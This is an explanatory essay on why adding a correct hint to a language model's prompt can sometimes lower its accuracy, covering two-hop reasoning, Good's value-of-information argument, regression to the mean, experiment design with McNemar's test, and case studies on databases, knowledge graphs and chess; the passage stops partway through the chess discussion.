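# Why giving a language model a correct answer can lower its accuracy

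## Why correct information is expected to help

A large language model answers a question by continuing the user's text, called the prompt. Adding correct information to the prompt usually improves the answer, but occasionally it causes the model to fail a question that it had answered correctly without it.

Take the question "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives nearly the same question as an example. Nikola Tesla, the inventor, died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Now put one true sentence in front of the question: "Tesla died at 86." The new version looks easier, because the model only has to name element 86. Yet a model that answers "radon" to the bare question may name some other element once the sentence is there. (The added sentence is an illustration and does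 not come from Greenblatt's tests.)

A hint is any correct information added to the prompt that bears on the answer. A component is one of the steps or facts that a task needs. A hint that states Tesla's age supplies the result of one component, so the age is the hinted component.

### How a model reaches an answer

A model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a fixed stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A hint is additional text that the model processes alongside the question.

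A language model can draw the facts for an answer from its prompt or from parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) compared the two sources by building chains of facts from the public database Wikidata and asking models questions that needed every fact in a chain. The models came from three open families, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. With two facts to combine, all of them scored 100% when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, hidden among sixteen decoy chains. They scored 37–64% when they had to recall the same kind of facts from memory, although they had answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. On chains of six facts, the models did best when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use both sources. They then scored 36–71%,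 compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone.

This is the usual pattern, and it is a good reason to expect hints to help. But it doesn't quite test the Tesla case, because the prompt contained every fact in the chain, while the Tesla hint gives only one of the two facts in its chain.

Whether the model may write before it answers also matters. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. When answering directly, the model replies only "Camilo José Cela". With a chain of thought, it first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, then gives the name. To enforce direct answering, Greenblatt counted a reply as wrong if it began with anything other than the answer or one of a few stock openings such as "answer:".

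Written reasoning makes a large difference on questions that combine facts. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, got 99.7% of Greenblatt's single facts right, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse on two-fact questions than the older Opus 4, which got 31% right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that chain four or five facts without written reasoning, but written reasoning accounts for most of the gain in capability since GPT-4, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

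The Tesla case is stranger when the model uses a chain of thought, because the model will normally write "Tesla died at 86" itself, then read it back as part of the text and rely on it. Yet the same sentence is supposed to do harm when a user writes it.

Researchers call the Tesla question a two-hop question, because the model has to look up one fact and use the result, called the bridge entity, to look up a second. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. Researchers usually write the two facts as triplets, as in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). The triplets are (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), where each r is a relation and e₂ is the bridge entity. For the Tesla question, e₁ is Tesla, e₂ is 86 and e₃ is radon.

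*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a conjecture about why combining two facts is so much harder than recalling each one. In training, a model learns to produce the bridge entity as the output of one fact and, separately, to start from it as the input of another. When the model answers directly, the same internal representation has to serve both roles in one pass, and a representation that suits the first may not suit the second. If that is right, a hint that states the bridge entity should remove the difficult part, because the number 86 is already in the text and the second lookup can start from there.

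### Good's argument that free information cannot hurt

An older, general argument also supports the expectation that correct information helps. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence", proving that for an ideal reasoner, making a free observation before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments back to Frank Ramsey, to Hosiasson in 1931 and to Leonard Savage in 1954.

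Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the proof with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. A bettor can stake $1 on the horse and will make a $1 profit if it wins. Before deciding whether to bet, she can listen to a free tip. Suppose she thinks the tipster is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and that Red Rum has an 80% chance of winning if the tip predicts a win and a 30% chance if it predicts a loss.

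1. Without the tip, his chance of winning is the average of 80% and 30%, or 55%. A bet is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = $0.10 in expectation. Staying out is worth nothing, so she bets.
2. If she listens and hears a forecast win, the bet is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = $0.60, and she bets.
3. If she hears a forecast loss, the bet is worth 0.30 − 0.70 = −$0.40, and she stays out.
4. Before she hears anything, then, listening is worth half of $0.60, or $0.30.

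The extra 20 cents come from the bad bets that she no longer makes. With other numbers the tip might never change her mind, and then listening would be worth exactly as much as not listening. It cannot be worth less, because one thing she can always do after hearing the tip is whatever she would have done without it. In symbols, let P(e) be the probability of hearing e, and V(a | e) the expected value of act a once she has heard it:

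Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ V(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · V(a | e)

On the left she chooses the best act for each thing she might hear, while on the right she has to choose one act for all of them.

We can apply this to question answering by treating each possible answer as an act that scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected value of an answer is then the probability that it is correct, and learning Tesla's age cannot lower it.

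Even if a model has no reason to trust a stranger's hint, that distrust would not make the hint harmful if the model were an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner only needs some estimate of how reliable the source is. If it judges the source worthless, it ignores the hint and is no worse off than it was without it.

The theorem concerns expectations, so a true hint can still lead to a wrong answer on a particular question, but a fall in average accuracy over many questions would be odd. The expectation also uses the reasoner's own probabilities, whereas accuracy counts actual successes. One of Hosiasson's two arguments, as Torsell reconstructs them, connects the two by assuming that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of events. Under that assumption, the better-informed bettor actually gains at least as much as the less-informed one. A model with badly calibrated probabilities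 has no such guarantee.

### Where a language model may break the assumptions

Good assumed a reasoner who always picks the act with the highest expected value and who updates by conditionalization, replacing the probability of each claim with its probability given what she has learned. He also assumed that looking uses no resources and does not affect the events that an act's success depends on. A language model might violate several of these assumptions, and two seem the most relevant.

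Correct information helps only if the model uses it correctly, and next-token prediction doesn't ensure that it will. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, along with the correct final answer, which the prompt attributed to a professor. GPT-4o answered about half of them correctly, compared with 18% without a hint. The hint therefore helped on average, but an ideal reasoner that placed some trust in the professor would have answered more of the problems correctly.

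Theorists knew well before language models that Good's result can fail when someone processes information poorly. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to flaws such as forgetfulness and taking a signal at face value. They also discuss a case that the philosopher Timothy Williamson had suggested for other purposes, in which the observer has none of these flaws. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. The observer can judge its position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so when she is offered a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the position is even, she buys it and loses. If the hand had been at an even position, she would have bought the matching bet on odd and lost that too. She would therefore have done better not to look, even though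 everything she learned was true and relevant.

Philosophers dispute whether perception really works like this. If it does, the premise that the observer can always tell exactly what evidence she has received is false. We don't know whether anything similar happens inside a language model, so the clock example is useful here mainly as a warning against assuming that true and relevant information is safe.

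The other assumption is that being told one thing does not change how the reasoner handles the rest of the task. Good's bettor still has her old plan and can fall back on it. A model given a hinted prompt does not have the answer it would have given without the hint. It computes a reply to a different text from scratch, and the hint may alter the second lookup as well as replace the first. For instance, the model may give the hinted component less weight than a result of its own, which is the idea of discounting. Without the fallback, the inequality no longer rules out that a correct hint lowers the model's accuracy.

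### What counts as an instance

A wrong answer counts as an example of this effect when the added information is true and relevant to the answer, and the model answers correctly without it. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. If the model would have failed anyway, the hint was useless rather than harmful. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. Marioriyad and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME from 18% to 42% across all the forms of correct hint they tried, but the model may still have failed some problems that it had solved without a hint. Detecting such losses requires measuring a harm rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, separately from a gain rate, the share of previously wrong answers that become correct.

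The information itself can take four forms, which leave the model with very different amounts of work.

| What the prompt supplies | Example for the Tesla question | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | "The answer is radon." | Repeat it, or check it first |
| A component's result | "Tesla died at 86." | Find element 86 |
| Supporting evidence | A biography with his dates of birth and death | Find the dates, work out the age, find the element |
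| A demonstration (a solved example) | The same question about Mozart, who died at 35, with the answer "bromine" | The whole task, with a model of the method and the form of reply |

Failure is most surprising when the model has been given the final answer, since it only had to copy it. Good's argument applies equally well to component results and supporting evidence, although a model has more chances to misread a long passage. The argument applies less to demonstrations. For example, a demonstration about Mozart's age carries no information about Tesla's age. It is relevant to the answer only because it shows what kind of reply the user wants and how to reach it.

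Greenblatt's results with demonstrations include something close to the effect. On questions that ask for the sum of two facts, with each question repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 84.7% with no demonstrations and 85.7% with ten. The smaller Sonnet 4 did better on average without them, though Greenblatt gives no figure for the gap in the text.

False hints don't meet the condition that the information be true, so the harm they do needs no special explanation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models passages that contained the correct answer. In some runs they also inserted one of the model's own earlier wrong answers, stated confidently, into the conversation. With the same passages, adding the wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, the drop was 32.9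 points. The false statement caused the drop, but a reader who saw only that accuracy was low despite good evidence in the prompt could blame the correct information.

Text with no bearing on the answer can still change a model's accuracy. When Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question helped about as much, though neither addition gave the models new information. An experiment that compares a bare prompt with a hinted one should therefore also include a prompt with filler of the same length.

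## What it means for a task to be already solved

The same hint can raise a model's accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one, even if it spoils the same share of correct answers on both. A model that already gets nearly everything right has few mistakes for the hint to fix and many correct answers for it to spoil. The drop in accuracy should therefore be easiest to see on tasks the model has already solved. But those tasks are hard to identify, and choosing them carelessly produces a drop even without a hint.

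### Gains, losses and the break-even point

Let a be the baseline accuracy, g the gain rate and h the harm rate. Without the hint, the model gets a share a of the questions right. The hint spoils a share h of these, which is ah of all the questions. The model gets the remaining 1 − a wrong, and the hint fixes a share g of them. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)g − ah

Suppose a hint fixes half of the wrong answers (g = 0.5) and spoils one correct answer in twenty (h = 0.05). On a test of 2,000 questions, the result depends heavily on how many the model answers correctly without the hint.

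| Baseline accuracy | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 500 | +22.5 points |
| 80% | 80 | 200 | +6 points |
| 95% | 95 | 50 | −2.25 points |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | −4.45 points |

The sign turns where (1 − a)g equals ah, which is at a = g/(g + h). Here that is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

In the top row, the hint turns 50 correct answers into wrong ones, but you can't tell this from accuracy alone. A hint with a 45% gain rate that never made a correct answer wrong would produce the same rise of 22.5 points.

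The formula already exists in research on self-correction, where a model sees its own earlier answer and tries again. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separated a model's ability to keep its right answers from its ability to fix its wrong ones. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then assumed that both rates stay constant from round to round. Under that assumption, accuracy converges to the break-even point, g/(g + h), wherever it starts, so a model that starts above that point gets worse with each round. They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions fitted well across eight models and eight datasets.

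That is some reason to take the two rates seriously, but a hint is unlikely to have the same rates on every test. More of the correct answers on a hard test are probably lucky, which would make them easier to spoil. The formula holds for any single test with its own g and h, but rates from a hard test don't reliably predict results on an easy one.

### Right once, right repeatedly, right however the question is put

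When a researcher says that a model has solved a question, she might mean that it answered correctly once, answers correctly on nearly every attempt, or still answers correctly when the question is reworded. Each definition can count a very different set of questions as solved.

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,272 questions from medical board exams. Qwen 3.5 2B, a small open model, got all five right on 20.9% of the questions. With one answer per question, it scored 51.8% on a separate set from the same benchmark. The gap was much smaller for the larger Qwen 3.5 4B on mathematical word problems. It got 85.5% right on all five attempts and scored 88.3% with one.

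Five correct answers out of five don't prove that a model is reliable. If its true success rate on a question is 90%, it will get all five right 59% of the time. Even twenty out of twenty is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as about 86%.

Another kind of test varies the wording of a question. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which covers literary and linguistic analysis, used a language model to write up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, instructing it to preserve the meaning and the expected answer. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure called retention, the share of initially correct questions that stay correct in all of up to eight presentations. Retention depends partly on the number of presentations. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering correctly each time, a question it got right at first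 would stay correct through seven more presentations only 48% of the time, even if the changes had no effect on the model.

Some researchers avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The model then gives much the same answer on every attempt, so every correct answer looks reliable. But the correct answer may have been only slightly more probable than a wrong one, in which case almost any edit to the prompt could make the model answer wrongly. Repeating the identical prompt would never reveal this. Wording therefore matters in research on hints, because adding a hint changes the prompt.

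### The fall that comes from choosing the questions

Suppose a researcher wants to test a hint only on questions a model can already answer. She runs 1,000 questions once, keeps the ones the model gets right, and runs those again with the hint. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, she keeps about 900. If the hint has no effect, the model will get about 810 of those right on the second run. Accuracy on the selected questions then falls from 100% to 90%, and the drop is wrongly attributed to the hint.

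Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the 900 correct answers were lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the second run. The 100 questions she discarded would have gone from no correct answers to about 90, offsetting the 90 she lost. The formula also gives a net change of zero. With a = 0.9, a plain rerun has an apparent harm rate of 10% and an apparent gain rate of 90%, so the change in accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. A harm rate above zero therefore doesn't by itself show that a hint does harm.

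The size of the error also depends on how difficulty varies across questions. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the apparent drop is 20 points. Suppose instead that it always gets half of the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the others. It still averages 80% on a single run, but it will average 85% when rerun on the questions it got right, so the apparent drop is 15 points.

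A real retest gives an idea of how large this can be. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes 18 flawed items that a model should reject. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected nine of them on the first run and eight on a second run with the same prompt, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same in both runs. Four of the nine correct verdicts must have become wrong, and three wrong verdicts must have become correct. That is an apparent harm rate of 44% with nothing added to the prompt. The set is tiny, and the model had clearly not solved it. On 18 matching items without the flaw, Opus 5 wrongly rejected none in either run, so the noise can be close to zero when a model is reliable.

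### Meaningless text moves answers in both directions

Greenblatt's appended numbers changed accuracy even though they gave the models no information. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how such filler affects performance on individual questions. They made ten passages of 10,000 tokens each from random pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and put them in front of questions from four benchmarks. They used 500 questions from each benchmark except the science test GPQA, which had only 190 usable ones.

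Eight models answered every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them (twice for each passage). The models either wrote no reasoning before replying or used the lowest reasoning setting available. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the noise.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring direction | Average fall in the worst-hit tenth of questions |
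|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The averages were mostly stable. GPT-5.5 moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 by no more than 2.1. Larger changes included a rise of 8.5 points for Gemini on GPQA and a fall of 5.9 for DeepSeek on a test of factual recall.

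Success rates on individual questions changed much more than the average did. The study measured these changes and did not count flipped answers. GPT-4.1's average did not change, so its 4.3 points of movement must have been about 2.2 points of gains cancelled by 2.2 points of losses. For GPT-5.4, losses of about 3.4 points outweighed gains of about 1.3. The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the movement.

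Some of the failures were on very easy questions. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without the pseudo-words, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then corrected this to 20. With the pseudo-words in front of the question, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and stopped.

Picking out the worst-hit questions reintroduces the selection error, because some of the largest measured falls will be partly due to chance. Before any correction, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell by 20.6 points. To estimate how much of that was noise, Zhang and colleagues drew simulated "with" and "without" groups from the same set of answers, all given without pseudo-words, and still found a fall of 10.6 points. They also used half of the answers to pick the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the fall, which gave 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4. The effect is therefore real, but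 selection error accounted for about half of the original figure for GPT-5.5.

The fragile questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes for one model had on average no correlation with those for another, so a researcher cannot use one model to predict which questions will make another unstable. Using a chain of thought reduced GPT-4.1's fall in the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4.

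These results show what a hint might do merely by being present, though they don't show a hint doing harm, since pseudo-words aren't hints. Just ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause noticeable instability, and "Tesla died at 86" is about that length.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Researchers can correct for selection error by measuring how many answers change when they add nothing, and subtracting that number. Alkiek and colleagues did this for improvements. They tested which kinds of added text, such as background facts, a procedure to follow or a list of common errors, could fix the mistakes of small models. They took every question that a model got wrong at least once in its first five attempts, and ran it again with each kind of text. A question counted as fixed only if three new answers were all correct.

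This standard is demanding, but a model can still meet it by luck. A model with a true success rate of 80% on a question will pass 51% of the time with no help. Alkiek and colleagues therefore also took three new answers with nothing added, and subtracted the share of questions that these fixed. On the medical questions that a model had got wrong five times out of five, adding background facts fixed 20% after the subtraction. Letting the model reason for longer, or taking a majority vote over three answers, fixed less than 7%.

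Their control is for gains, but the same procedure works for losses. It would count how many previously solved questions the model fails with the hint, then subtract how many it fails on new attempts without the hint. Alkiek and colleagues also counted correct answers that became wrong after they added text, but they used single greedy answers and did not subtract failures on new attempts without the text.

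In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) applied the idea to changes in both directions. A DeepSeek model answered 400 questions using passages from a small search index, then from one seven times larger. It answered each question twice with each index. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because 46 of 800 comparisons went from matching the reference answer to not matching it and 34 went the other way.

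Based on the accuracy figures, about 133 of the 800 answers matched initially, so the apparent harm rate was 35%. Most of those losses may not be due to the larger index. Answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time between the two conditions, but also 10.9% of the time when Ning and Li asked again under the same condition. The larger index accounts for the remaining 10.25 points. The study is useful as a guide to method, but it isn't evidence about hints, because the model was far from having solved these questions and the added passages were not always correct or relevant.

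### The minimum experiment

An experiment that could show a correct hint doing harm on solved questions needs at least the following.

1. Ask each question several times without the hint, and use these answers only to decide which questions the model has solved.
2. Collect new answers to the solved questions under three prompts: the bare question, the question with the hint, and the question with a neutral insertion of the same length in the same place. Collect at least two answers per question under each prompt.
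3. Compare the answers question by question.
4. Count the answers that the hint spoils and the answers that it fixes, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

The separate screening round deals with selection error. Some questions that the model answered correctly by luck will still pass, but the resulting drop in accuracy on retesting will be the same under all three prompts. At least two answers per prompt are needed to measure how often the model's answers differ, although twenty, as in the pseudo-word study, would be much better.

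Comparing the hint with the bare prompt shows whether the hint lowers the model's accuracy. Comparing it with the neutral insertion shows whether the hint's content is responsible, or just the extra text. When Alkiek and colleagues gave small models instructions picked at random from their collection, average accuracy on the medical questions fell by 2.0 points, whereas instructions relevant to the question raised it by 10.6 points. Accuracy was therefore 12.6 points higher with relevant instructions than with random ones.

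Adding a single ordinary sentence can cause a harm rate close to the 5% in the example above. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that choose from a fixed list of options. For each question that a system got right, they marked the wrong option it ranked highest. A language model then added one sentence of background without knowing which option was marked. The sentence was not supposed to affect the correct answer, yet it moved between 2.2% and 8.4% of the correct decisions to the marked option. Moves to other wrong options did not count, so the total harm may have been larger. When Xu and colleagues instead searched for damaging additions, with up to 64 tries per question, they could redirect 61–73% of the decisions. Researchers should therefore settle on the wording of a hint before seeing any results, since trying many versions and reporting the worst would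 make almost any hint look harmful.

Pairing matters because noise can easily hide a fall of two or three points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores which answers belong to the same problem, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger reductions in controlled experiments between similar models, and a model with and without a hint should be more similar still.

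For the last step, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which looks only at questions where the two prompts gave different results. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, questions on which both agree carry no information about a difference. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right with the neutral insertion and wrong with the hint, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The statistic is

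χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 solved questions once under each prompt. It fails 90 with the hint and 60 with the neutral insertion, including 20 that it fails under both. Then it fails 70 only with the hint (b) and 40 only with the neutral insertion (c), so the statistic is 29²/110, or about 7.6. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 0.6% of the time. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models on Yiddish, calculates the probability that 110 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least as lopsided as 70 to 40.

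The researcher can then say that the content of the hint lowered the model's accuracy by about 3 points. Without the neutral prompt, she might have reported a harm rate of 9%, three times as much. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, b would be 7, c would be 4, and the statistic would be about 0.4, too small to be evidence of an effect.

McNemar's test detects only a difference between the two counts. If the hint spoiled 70 answers and fixed 70 others, the test would show no difference, so the researcher should report both numbers, along with how often answers change between two runs of the same prompt. The test also takes one result per question from each prompt. If she has twenty answers per question, she can't treat them as separate questions, but she can average them and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, as both Zhang and colleagues and Ning and Li did.

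Testing several models also raises the chance of a false positive. If a hint had no effect on any of eight models, eight independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing by question. The same applies when a researcher tries eight hints on one model.

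## Hints that lower accuracy and hints that raise it

Correct hints usually raise accuracy. Four recent studies contain results that look like exceptions, but none includes the full experiment described above, so how to interpret these results depends heavily on what the researchers added to the prompt and what they compared it with. Some of the apparent drops in accuracy turn out not to be drops. Others are probably real, though none is as clear as the Tesla example.

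### Advice about a database

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested models as agents, which can run code and query files before they answer. One task gave the agent a randomly generated company database and asked how many orders above a certain value came from customers in a certain region. Roig examined the failures of two models and found that they often guessed the database's structure instead of inspecting it, and that they misjudged what one column contained. Roig then wrote an easier version that told the agent to start by examining the schema (the description of the tables and columns) and renamed the column from LOC_CD to REGION. The average score across all models rose from 19.56 to 29.25 out of 30, and the score of one small model, Qwen3 4B, rose from about 1 to 26.

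Roig made the same changes to a harder task, which asked for six figures and counted an attempt as a failure if any was wrong. Agents that found no matching records had sometimes assumed that their query was faulty and changed it, so Roig also added a note that the answer was zero if a company did not appear in the database. The average score rose only from 5.84 to 7.33 out of 30, and the best model in the benchmark, Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, got worse. Roig tested that model twice at full precision and once compressed.

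| Version of Qwen3 235B | Successes without the hints | Successes with the hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 2507, first test | 172 of 240 (71.7%) | 135 of 240 (56.2%) | −15.4 points |
| Instruct 2507, second test | 163 of 240 (67.9%) | 141 of 240 (58.8%) | −9.2 points |
| Instruct 2507, compressed | 181 of 240 (75.4%) | 172 of 240 (71.7%) | −3.8 points |
| Original release | 110 of 240 (45.8%) | 132 of 240 (55.0%) | +9.2 points |

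The fall in the compressed version could easily be chance, and the gain in the original release is borderline. But the two full-precision tests together fell from 335 successes out of 480 to 276. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. Roig picked this model from 35 configurations, which makes it easier to find an accidental fall, but that doesn't explain a fall this large.

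A drop of 12.3 points from a baseline of 69.8% also means that the harm rate, the share of otherwise successful attempts that the hints spoiled, was at least about 18%.

Much of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from capitalization errors. The task gave values such as "active" in lower case, and without the hints the model tended to copy them into its queries as written. With the hints it more often wrote "Active", apparently following an expected database convention, and a search for "Active" can miss records labelled "active". Roig puts the increase in such errors at 13–16%, which would account for the whole drop if these are percentage points. With the hints, the model also stopped sampling the data to check its assumptions, though it had done this in only 15 of 480 attempts without them.

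This is the best evidence in the four studies that true and relevant information can make a capable model less accurate. It is still quite different from the Tesla case, because Roig gave the agent advice on procedure, a clearer column name and a rule about zeros, but not the result of any component. Roig made all three changes at once, so we can't tell which of them lowered accuracy. The model also couldn't solve the task reliably without the hints, failing 30% of the time. Because each attempt used a freshly generated database, we can't check whether a particular success turned into a failure.

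### Facts from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, the same form researchers use to write out two-hop questions. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, along with correct facts assembled for each question. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of a reply match those of the correct answer.

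One experiment compared three ways of delivering the facts.

- When the prompt contained only the chain of facts that leads to the answer, the models scored 0.604.
- When it also contained other true facts about related things, up to 50 in total, they scored 0.578.
- In a stepwise version, Canedo split each question into its steps. At each step the model saw only the correct facts for that step, along with the answer to the previous one. The models then scored 0.520.

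The stepwise version resembles the Tesla hint because it gives the model a bridge entity and asks for the next lookup. Canedo attributes the low score to the models losing sight of the question as a whole. Errors may also have compounded. The facts were correct, but if each step relied on the model's own answer to the previous one, one mistake would spoil every later step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get three in a row right only 73% of the time.

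Whichever explanation is right, the models had correct facts in all three versions. The experiment therefore compares better and worse ways of delivering hints, and doesn't show that any hint did worse than no hint.

Canedo made that comparison separately but has since retracted the result, in which the facts appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that needed three facts and by 0.338 on questions that needed four. Only the prompt with the facts told the models to "answer using only the provided facts". Even with no facts in the prompt, that instruction lowered the models' score from 0.299 to 0.035, because they largely obeyed it and didn't use their own knowledge.

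When Canedo put the instruction in both prompts, the facts raised the score for every length of chain. The gain ranged from 0.809 on one-fact questions to 0.147 on four-fact questions, though the latter could be chance. This removes the error, but it also makes harm almost impossible to detect. A model that may not use its own knowledge gets almost no questions right without the facts, so there are almost no correct answers that adding the facts could make wrong.

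A more useful comparison lets the models use their own knowledge in both conditions. In this table, the baselines for one, two and three facts are calculated as the score with the facts minus the reported change.

| Facts needed | Number of questions | F1 without the facts | F1 with correct facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46 | 0.17 | 0.87 | +0.70 |
| Two | 36 | 0.31 | 0.54 | +0.23 |
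| Three | 29 | 0.39 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| Four | 12 | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.12 |

On the four-fact questions, the models did worse with correct facts than with none. A difference this large would arise by chance 0.6% of the time, according to Canedo's test. If the result holds up, it is a real instance of the effect, because the facts were true and relevant and the models often answered correctly without them.

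Canedo treats the matter as open, and there are reasons to be careful. The test had only twelve questions, and the facts supplied were often incomplete and contained the answer to only four of them. The two prompts also differed, since one asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge and the other invited them to combine that knowledge with the information supplied.

The harm may arise because the facts are incomplete. A model that could have answered from memory relies instead on true facts that don't include the answer. An ideal reasoner would notice the gap and fall back on memory. The facts contained the answer in 76 of 82 cases for the one- and two-fact questions, which come from a different benchmark, but in only 16 of 43 cases for the longer questions. The gains in the table therefore shrink both as the baseline rises and as the facts become less complete, and it's impossible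 to tell from these data which is responsible.

Extra text doesn't seem to cause the drop in accuracy. In another experiment, Canedo kept the chain in the prompt and the total at 50 facts, but replaced all the other facts with unrelated ones. F1 changed by only 0.003.

### Legal moves in chess

In chess, taking information away from a model appeared to help it. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play an opponent that chose its moves at random. On each turn, the model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. The score was the percentage of available points it won, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half.

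They tested variations of this setup on OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both at low reasoning effort, with 30 games for each variation.

| Setup | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the model asks for the board and the legal moves | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Standard, but with the board in FEN notation | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| Board in FEN notation, no list of legal moves available | 86.7 | 36.7 |
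| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3 | 68.3 |
| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| Board, legal moves and all earlier moves in the prompt | 95.0 | 66.7 |

When o4-mini was not given a list of legal moves, its score appeared to rise from 73.3 to 86.7. Kolasani and colleagues suggest that some models may do better with their own reasoning. But they also changed how they displayed the board. The standard display shows only where the pieces are, which isn't always enough to work out the legal moves, because castling depends on what happened earlier in the game. For the games without a list, they therefore used FEN, a one-line code that includes castling rights.

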